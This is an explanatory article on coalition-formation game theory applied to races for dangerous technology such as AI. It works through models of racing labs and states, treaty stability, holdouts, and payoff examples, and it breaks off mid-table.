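# Coalitions and holdouts in races for dangerous technology: what it takes for everyone to join

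## The race, the coalition and those outside it

Coalition formation is the branch of game theory that studies which actors agree to act together, on what terms, and who stays outside. Economists have used it to study cartels and, for about three decades, environmental treaties. It suits agreements to hold back a dangerous technology because no higher authority can make sovereign states sign. Here, a coalition is a group of states or companies that agree to act together, usually to restrain development. The grand coalition contains every actor in the game. A holdout is an actor that could join but refuses.

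The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea acquired them after signing and then leaving. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite this record in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants to halt AI development short of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). They credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but they think even one such failure would be too many for a treaty on superintelligence.

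### A prize and a shared hazard

The first actor to reach the goal in such a race wins a prize, which may be a market, a military lead or political supremacy. Development also creates a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that falls on all actors no matter who causes it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories in this position. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

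The resulting gap can be large. In Gan's model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. Gan took the 75 percent as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not predictions.

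*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a similar choice for two states, which can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to the rival without a catastrophe is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything, and when W is 0, the loser does just as well as the winner. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which may exceed 1 because losing control of the technology may be far worse than losing the race.

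Fear of catastrophe doesn't always produce restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which actors deploy early even though their expected result is negative, because waiting is worth so little when the winner takes nearly everything. The paper extends this beyond AI to any race with a shared risk of catastrophe and a prize for the winner alone. The size of the prize is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the winner of an AI race may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, which would weaken the reason to race.

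If only some of the actors sign an agreement, its effect depends on what they agree to. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. A speed limit that binds only one lab does somewhat better, but its rivals only partly match its slowdown, and the industry gets only part of the safety it would get if every lab obeyed the limit.

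### The membership game

Much of the formal work on treaties uses a game in two stages. Each actor first decides whether to join, and then everyone decides how much to hold back. The members choose jointly to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider maximises its own. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) describes this structure for climate treaties, where actors choose their level of emissions in the second stage. In a technology race, they would choose a speed of development. Before deciding whether to join, each actor works out what members and outsiders would do in the second stage.

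An actor joins if its payoff inside is at least its outside payoff, which is what it gets if it stays out or leaves, given how the others then behave. In symbols, actor *i* joins coalition *S* when

*M*ᵢ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) ≥ *O*ᵢ(*S*)

where *M*ᵢ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) is what *i* receives as a member of the enlarged coalition, and *O*ᵢ(*S*) is what it receives outside while *S* goes ahead without it. A coalition is stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

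A small invented example makes the rule concrete. Take three actors, A, B and C. Restraint costs the actor that practises it 10 and makes the world safer by an amount worth 6 to each of the three. No actor restrains itself alone, since it would pay 10 to get 6. Two actors that decide together count the gain to both, so each one's restraint brings the pair 12 for a cost of 10, and they go ahead. Three actors together count 18. There are five ways to group three actors, with these payoffs:

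| Grouping | Who holds back | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each alone | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together, C alone | A and B | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| A and C together, B alone | A and C | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| B and C together, A alone | B and C | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C together | All three | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The grand coalition produces the largest total, 24, and each actor prefers it to the race, where all get nothing. But if A and B have already agreed, C refuses to join because it would get 8 inside the coalition and 12 outside.

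When C stands alone, it gets 0 in the first row and 12 in the second, although only the grouping of A and B has changed. The characteristic function, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944, gives each coalition a single number, so it cannot represent this difference. Thrall and Lucas generalised it in *N‐person games in partition function form* (1963). Their partition function gives a worth *V*(*S*, *π*) to a coalition *S* within a partition *π*, which lists how all the actors are grouped. Here *V*({C}, {{A}, {B}, {C}}) = 0 and *V*({C}, {{A, B}, {C}}) = 12.

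The numbers come from an underlying ordinary game. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Chan, 2024) describes how to calculate them. For each possible grouping of the players, every coalition picks a joint strategy that maximises its members' total payoff, the coalitions play against one another, and the result for each coalition is recorded.

An actor's payoff from leaving also depends on how the others regroup. Suppose all three have joined and C is considering leaving. If A and B would stay together, C would get 12 by leaving, so it leaves. If A and B would split up and race, C would get 0 by leaving, so it stays and gets 8. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let an actor that is considering leaving assign probabilities to the ways the others might regroup. With the payoffs above, C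 stays if it thinks the chance of A and B staying together is two thirds or less, since two thirds of 12 is 8.

Much of the theory depends on what the remaining members are assumed to do when one leaves. The usual stability test for the two-stage game assumes that they keep to the agreement, and it typically predicts small coalitions. A rival tradition assumes that any departure destroys the agreement, and it predicts the grand coalition, which everyone joins. Grabisch and colleagues trace the disagreement to these assumptions. Neither seems right for every case. The United States and China would probably not resume a race because a state with no AI industry had withdrawn, but one of them could easily resume it if the other withdrew.

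### Safer, but perhaps shut out

An externality is the effect of a coalition on actors outside it. Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme (2025), in *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities*, give a simple test: externalities exist if some actor prefers one grouping to another even though its own coalition is the same in both. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call externalities positive if a merger between other coalitions raises a coalition's worth, and negative if it lowers it. A and B's agreement raises C's worth from 0 to 12, so its externality is positive. Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, argue that many economic problems have positive externalities. The externality is negative when two drug companies develop a medicine together, because their competitors lose ground.

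Restraint in a technology race can both reduce the danger to an outsider and help it catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms with capabilities *A*₁ and *A*₂. Firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂), where *α* > *β* > 0, so its own progress helps it and its rival's progress hurts it. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and the risk of one rises, or at least does not fall, as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of what safety measures can handle. If the leading firm pauses at a dangerous level, the other firm faces less risk than it otherwise would and has a chance to catch up.

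But besides pausing, members of a coalition may pool their research or keep essential equipment to themselves. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A state outside that treaty would be safer because of it, but would lose access to the hardware it needs to compete.

The three-actor example shows how the two effects combine. Let A and B deny C some technology, at a loss to C of *L*. C's outside payoff drops from 12 to 12 − *L*. The agreement leaves C worse off than the original race only if *L* is above 12. C joins much sooner than that, once *L* reaches 4, because its outside payoff is then no better than the 8 it would get inside. So an agreement can benefit outsiders on balance and still give them a reason to come in. The prize pulls the other way. If C expects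 that racing on alone will win it something worth a further 5, its outside payoff before any denial is 17, and *L* has to reach 9. (This leaves out what denial costs A and B, which in practice is unlikely to be nothing.)

### Four kinds of outsider

A free-rider wants the agreement to succeed without it. C is a free-rider when it takes its 12 and leaves the burden to A and B. C would fall back to 0 if the coalition failed, so a believable prospect of collapse might persuade it to join.

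A competitor that wants to win has less to fear from collapse, because it would return to a race it thinks it has a good chance of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on agreements enforced through AI hardware, treats joining a treaty as a gamble. A state that is ahead weighs an equal share inside the treaty against its probability of winning outside it, the value of winning and the probability of doom. It refuses to join if it is likely enough to win, values winning enough and thinks the danger is small enough. The paper's calculations suggest that a state with an 80 percent chance of winning might still do better to join, but this depends on values for the prize and the danger that the state may not accept.

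States that are behind can also be competitors. Roussel and colleagues find that under some conditions, which they call "Subversion", the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the state behind it sees the pause as an opportunity and races. Outsiders cannot easily tell a competitor from a free-rider, because both decline to sign.

An excluded actor satisfies the joining rule on its side, since it wants to join, but the members keep it out. They may have good reason to do so. Finus and Rundshagen find that, in games with positive externalities, agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive membership, where existing members must consent to each entrant, than under open membership, where anyone may join.

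Finally, some actors cannot join even if they and the members want them to. Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the NPT and has an unsettled diplomatic status. It has nevertheless declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. Better terms would do little for an actor that has no way to accept them, so it needs another legal route.

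### What "everyone" means

People who call for universal participation may mean that every state should join. This version is the easiest to measure, but the number of members can be misleading. Almost every state has joined the NPT, yet several of those outside it have built nuclear weapons.

They may instead mean every actor able to develop the technology. This definition excludes states with no relevant programme and adds companies, which matter a great deal in AI. It can still miss those who supply the racers but don't race themselves, such as Taiwan's chip industry.

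From here on, "universal participation" means that every actor whose absence would defeat the agreement's purpose has joined, which is the most useful sense of the term. Which actors those are depends on how the danger arises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm's capability creates danger, so a pause by a firm that is behind doesn't improve safety until the point at which that firm would otherwise have taken the lead. In Gan's model, each lab's research adds its own danger, so every absence leaves some risk in place, though perhaps not enough to make the agreement pointless.

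The list also changes over time. Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries because those left out could catch up. Writing in late 2025, they guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up, probably in a couple of years. On those estimates, an agreement that could safely leave a state out at signing might need that state two years later.

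## How the number of competitors changes the risk

An actor that stays outside an agreement remains a competitor in the race. How much danger it adds depends on how many others are racing and how they respond when one of them slows down or some merge. Researchers have studied this with several models of the race that leave out agreements.

### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random skill *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Skill mostly decides who wins when *µ* is large, but a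 mediocre team can win by taking fewer precautions when *µ* is small.

A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and explain that at *e* = 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At *e* = 1, it regards the two as equally bad.

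Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*µ*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its victory now carries an extra risk *ε* of disaster. That costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

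*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Each extra team lowers everyone's chance of winning, so a team has less reason to care how safe its own victory would be.

If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's choice of safety depends on its lead Δ over the second-best team. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *s* = Δ/*e* before the second team has a reason to overtake. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Extra teams raise the risk because the second-best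 team is more likely to be close behind. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, the average risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, both higher than when the teams had no information.

Adding teams can make a race safer. If each team knows only its own skill, mainly the unskilled ones take big risks, and with many teams the winner is seldom unskilled. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the formula in Armstrong and colleagues gives a risk of 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. But adding teams lowers the risk only when skill matters far more than risk-taking, and such races are fairly safe to begin with.

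Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. Reducing enmity helps too. In Bova and colleagues' version, firms promise to give away part of whatever they win. If every firm pledged half of its prize to causes whose funding it regarded as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, enmity would in effect fall from 1 to 0.625. The leader in the example above could then raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32, because losing would be less bad for the team behind it.

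### The hurdle for one more month

In Gan's model, safety spending is fixed and the labs choose their speed. Each of *N* labs devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research. A bigger share brings forward the month *T* in which the lab reaches the goal, but it leaves less time for safety research along the way. The payoff of a lab is

*e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*Πp* + *B*)

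Here *H* is the cumulative hazard of the whole industry, so the first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens. The second factor discounts the future at a monthly rate *r*. In the third factor, *Π* is the prize, *p* is the lab's probability of winning it, and *B* is what the lab is worth without it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, so when *κ* is large, a lab that arrives early is almost certain to win.

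Consider a lab that is deciding whether to take one more month, while its rivals carry on as before. Let *V* be the hazard that a month of delay removes along one lab's path. Each lab carries only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the delay lowers the total by *V*/*N*. Against that, the lab loses *r* because everything it hopes for comes a month later. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. For evenly matched labs this second loss is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything that the industry stands to gain. The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle:

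*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

A common rule delays every lab by one month. The industry gets the full reduction *V*, no lab's odds of winning change, and the only loss is *r*. The rule is therefore worthwhile if *V* ≥ *r*.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month, *κ* at 0.075 and the prize at three times *B*, which makes *π* equal to 3/(3 + *N*). For two labs, the hurdle is 0.5 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6, or 5.0 percent a month. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way.

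| | *Nr* (% a month) | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

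The takeoff period runs from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. With three labs, the hurdle when they race is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. If all three had to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent under the common rule. It would still be 54 percent if they raced, partly because they would respond to the requirement by racing faster.

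Most of the figures in the row for three labs are assumptions. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan chose the 50 percent research share himself and set *κ* so that the model would reproduce it. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the racing hurdle for three labs falls to 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The common rule in the table is also extreme, since its research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete stop. A rule that could delay the goal by no more than 12 months would leave the risk at 47 percent.

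The effect of an extra lab depends on another assumption, that a given research share produces the same total hazard however many labs there are. Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that every new lab adds its own hazard. His formula then gives a hurdle of 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three, and 8.0 percent for four. Labs do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates because there are more labs.

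### When one lab holds back

Suppose one of the three labs slows to the research share the common rule would set, and the other two are free to respond. Gan finds that the other two cut their own research from 50 percent to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. The proportion is similar under a milder limit. If one lab slows to 10 percent research, it achieves 30 percent of the reduction that would result if the same limit bound everyone.

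The rivals' response accounts for only a small part of this. Under Gan's formula for total hazard, one lab's restraint would lower the risk to about 61 percent even if the others stayed at full speed. With two labs restrained and the third still at 50 percent research, the risk would be about 40 percent, and with all three restrained it would be 6 percent. The first lab to hold back removes about 14 percentage points of risk, the second about 22 and the third about 34. Making one lab safe often doesn't change the outcome while other labs are still likely to cause a catastrophe. This is a strong reason to want the last holdout to join, although the calculation leaves out how the third lab would respond to the other two.

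And rivals don't necessarily slow down. When one lab holds back, the others' chances of winning improve, and this affects them in two ways. They have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But a month's lead also changes a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half. If there are many labs, each starts well below one half, so better odds make speed more rewarding. Gan shows that for small changes among evenly matched labs, the rivals slow down if

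*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

and speed up if *Π*/*B* is smaller. The right-hand side is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. A single rival therefore always slows down a little. With three labs and a prize of three times *B*, the two effects cancel exactly, and the rivals slow down only because the restraint in the example is so large. With four labs and the same prize, the rivals would speed up if they had any room left to do so.

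Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, they find that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, whereas Gan's labs have a fixed safety budget. It is unclear which model better describes real companies, so it would be risky to design an agreement that works only if outsiders follow the members' example.

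### Merging the competitors

In Gan's model, going from three labs to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent. A merger may not have the same effect, because the model removes the third lab's computing power along with the lab, while two labs that merged would presumably pool theirs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to modeling a real merger by holding the industry's total resources fixed and varying the number of firms that share them. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed and raises the probability of doom if artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks) arrives. They also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. According to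 UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on the same cutoff in the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources may go into safety as well as speed and make the outcome safer. A coalition that denies chips to everybody, regardless of how many competitors remain, could therefore do harm in some markets. The policy Dziuda describes combines fewer competitors with more support for each.

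Gan finds another way to unite the labs. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would be fully exposed to the hazard its own research increased. The two parts of the racing hurdle above *r* would disappear, and the labs would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, publication would achieve less than this, because a delay of a few months in publishing restores some of the head start, labs can keep part of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish.

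### Racing, pacing and the level of danger

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each can see what the other has done. Safety measures improve at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, and danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of those measures. Firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, advancing no faster than safety does.

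The result depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it is to race forever from a safe start. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), where *α* and *β* again stand for the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's. When the effective hazard is below this amount, the extra growth is worth the danger even for the two firms jointly, and they race. A firm that slows down alone, against a rival that never stops racing, gives up a larger amount of growth, (1 − *g*)*α*. When the effective hazard is above this larger amount, a firm is better off slowing down even on its own. Racing regardless of circumstances is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

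Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are equilibria. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where both firms would be better off pacing. If the leader paces while its rival races, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it also races. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. An agreement could do a lot of good in this range, because it only has to change what each firm expects of the other. At low hazard, an agreement would have to work against both firms' interests, at least in terms of profit.

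Firms may keep racing even when the danger is high. If they are already far ahead of safety when the game begins, the leader keeps racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. The incentives also depend on who bears the losses from a disaster. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) concludes that a race with a negative expected value stops only if the developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and he derives how much private liability this would take. A firm that waits may have very little to protect in a race for a single prize, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it keeps earning profits that a disaster would end.

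Information also affects the risk differently in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model inside a company and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races through a delay of *L* gains a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, the lead is three months' progress at full speed. For intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. In the older model, where teams choose their safety once and have no agreement to protect, knowledge about rivals increases the risk. Teams that do have an agreement need to see whether the others are keeping it, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

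### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up, which does no harm as long as the leader's capability is the only source of danger. Roussel and colleagues model two states in a race where the laggard's racing is dangerous, because a laggard that races may win, and its victory carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find four "worlds", which depend on how far ahead the leader is and on the cost *C* of a catastrophe, measured on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Their formulas give the following ranges for *C* when the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The leader in the last column has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

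| World | What the states do | Equal rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

When there is a clear leader and *C* is 2, the leader's chance of winning drops from 88 to 62 percent if it pauses while the laggard races, and the laggard's rises from 12 to 38 percent. The leader accepts this because the probability of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent. The laggard prefers to race because it expects the leader to pause, so assurances from the leader would not stop it. It would stop if it considered a catastrophe nearly four times as bad as winning is good, or if losing safely were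 worth about a third as much as winning, instead of nothing.

Diplomacy has the most to offer in the Trust world. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gets a similar result from a simpler game between two equal rivals. When the probability of doom is low, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. When it is higher, each prefers to pause if the other does too. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this change happens at a probability of 10 percent.

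In Roussel and colleagues' model, one of the states still wins after both have paused, so "pause" means something closer to development with full precautions than to an indefinite halt. A state that expected a real halt would also have to weigh losing the prize.

### What two players leave out

Roussel and colleagues defend their choice of two players by arguing that very few states have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. That is reasonable, but a two-player model leaves out most of what a coalition is. The only coalition two players can form is the grand coalition, which has no outsiders to enjoy its benefits or suffer its effects. If either player leaves, the agreement ends. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is sustained by the threat that both firms will race forever after any departure. With three or more players,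 the remaining members have to decide whether to carry on, and a threat to give up an agreement that still benefits them may not be believable.

Two-player results can also lead to wrong conclusions about races with more competitors. In Gan's formula, a single rival always slows down in response to restraint, but three rivals may not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses needs only one other firm to stop when that firm catches up. If a third firm were close behind, the leader would need both rivals to stop.

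The model by Armstrong and colleagues has enough teams to show what happens when only some of them merge. Suppose there are five teams, none of which knows anything about any team's skill, and *µ* and *e* are both 1. Each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n* and then succeeds with probability 1/*n*, so its expected payoff is 1/*n*², or 0.04. Now suppose some of them merge into one team, no more skilled than any other, and share its winnings equally.

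| Teams that merge | Risk of disaster | Each merged team gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – | 0.04 |
| Three of five | 67% | 0.037 | 0.111 |
| Four of five | 50% | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| All five | 0% | 0.2 | – |

If three of the five teams merge, the world becomes safer and the payoff of the two outsiders nearly triples, but the merged teams end up slightly worse off. If all five merge, everyone does far better than in the race. But once four have merged, the fifth team gets a payoff of 0.25 by staying out and only 0.2 by joining. Pooling the members' skill would make mergers more attractive, because the merged team would win more often. Without that advantage, each team would prefer to stay out while the others merge.

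## Why members leave an agreement that benefits everyone

Members of an agreement face the same temptation as the fifth team in the merger example, which preferred to stay out once the others had merged. When restraint also makes outsiders safer, a member that leaves keeps most of that safety without having to restrain itself. Whether it gains by leaving depends on what the remaining members do next.

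Economists usually check a coalition against two conditions. According to Grabisch and colleagues, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin, Gabszewicz and Weymark proposed them in 1983 to study cartels that fix prices. A coalition *S* is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

*M*ᵢ(*S*) ≥ *O*ᵢ(*S* ∖ {*i*}) for every *i* in *S*

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

*O*ᵢ(*S*) ≥ *M*ᵢ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) for every *i* outside *S*

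As before, *M* is what an actor gets as a member and *O* is what it gets outside. Each condition is for one actor joining or leaving while everyone else's membership stays fixed. The remaining members may still change their behaviour, and they stop holding back if restraint no longer makes them better off as a group.

### Ten actors

Suppose there are ten identical actors. An actor that holds back loses 10 but gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 3 each. Nobody holds back alone, since that would mean losing 10 to gain 3. A coalition of *k* members counts the benefit to all its members, so each member's restraint is worth 3*k* to the group. This exceeds the loss only if the coalition has at least four members. Each member then gets 3*k* − 10, and each outsider gets 3*k*.

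| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 100 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | 15 | 120 |
| 7 | 11 | 21 | 18 | 140 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 160 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 | 24 | 180 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 27 | 200 |

A coalition of all ten is not stable, because each member gets 20 but would get 27 by leaving if the other nine kept holding back. A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would stop holding back, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Outsiders have no reason to join, because an outsider that did would see its payoff fall from 12 to 5.

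A member that leaves an agreement of any size from five to ten gains 7, because it saves its cost of 10 and loses the benefit of 3 from its own restraint. Adding members makes an agreement more valuable but doesn't give anyone more reason to stay. A departure changes what the others do only when the agreement has four members. That four-member agreement is the stable one, but it produces only 80 of a possible 200, and its outsiders do six times as well as its members.

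A worse outcome also passes both tests. If two or fewer actors have joined, nobody holds back, and one more entrant wouldn't change that. No actor has a reason to join or leave on its own, so an agreement may never start.

### Two, three or four members

Economists also find small coalitions in much richer models. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses one model in which the number of signatories, the terms of the agreement and the behaviour of outsiders are determined together. In a second model, countries repeat the same game forever, and the agreement must be renegotiation-proof, which means that after a violation the countries must not all prefer to call off the punishment. In both models, agreements without an outside enforcer can do little when many countries share the resource.

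Carraro and Siniscalco published a similar result in 1993. Grabisch and colleagues summarise these early papers as finding that only two or three countries typically join unless something else rewards them for joining. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved a version in which signatories set their emissions first and outsiders respond. With more than four countries, only one agreement is stable, and it has two, three or four signatories. Their welfare is then close to its lowest, much as coalition members in the ten-actor case get least when there are four of them.

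*Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2022) describes models of international environmental agreements in which coalitions are small when all countries choose at once and larger when members choose first. The small coalitions achieve little, and even the larger ones improve welfare very little, which economists call the paradox of cooperation.

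Real countries are not identical, and some have more to lose than others. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, let countries differ in how sensitive they are to pollution and found no larger stable coalitions than with identical countries. With two types of country, any stable coalition was very small, and if the types differed enough, it contained countries of only one type. Differences could even break up an agreement that would otherwise have been stable.

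In an example from Grabisch and colleagues, four countries earn income from activities that pollute. Countries 1, 2 and 3 suffer from the total pollution, while country 4 does not.

| Agreement | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets | Country 3 gets | Country 4 gets | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57 | 6.07 | 1.57 | 4.50 | 15.65 |
| 1 and 2 | 11.78 | 6.28 | 2.56 | 4.50 | 14.40 |
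| 1, 2 and 3 | 12.41 | 6.91 | 2.41 | 4.50 | 12.41 |
| All four | 13.41 | 7.91 | 3.41 | 3.08 | 11.25 |

When countries 1 and 2 agree to cut emissions, each gains 0.21. Country 3 gains 0.99 without joining, and it emits slightly more than before, because further pollution does less harm once the total has fallen. If it joined, it would have to cut its emissions by about a third. The other two would also cut more, but country 3's payoff would still drop from 2.56 to 2.41. The only stable agreements are between pairs of vulnerable countries, and a pair achieves about a third of the total gain that all four could achieve.

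Coalitions stay this small in climate models partly because outsiders undo some of the members' cuts by emitting more, and partly because each further cut is worth less than the one before. A dangerous technology may work differently. In Gan's model, the last lab to hold back removes more risk than the first. An actor that leaves the grand coalition loses the benefit of its own restraint, so it will stay if that benefit is larger than what it sacrifices by holding back. In the ten-actor example, the tenth actor's restraint would have to be worth 10 to it instead of 3. So the small-coalition result is least convincing where a single unsafe project could undo the benefit of everyone else's caution.

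### Cheaper restraint, fewer members

*A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (Karp and Zhao, 2006) discusses a model with the same form as the ten-actor example. In this model, the stable size of a coalition is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit to each actor, rounded up to a whole number. In the example, 10/3 rounds up to four. The following variations on the example show an odd consequence of this rule.

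| Cost of restraint | Benefit to each actor | Stable size | Total gain | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 | 250 |
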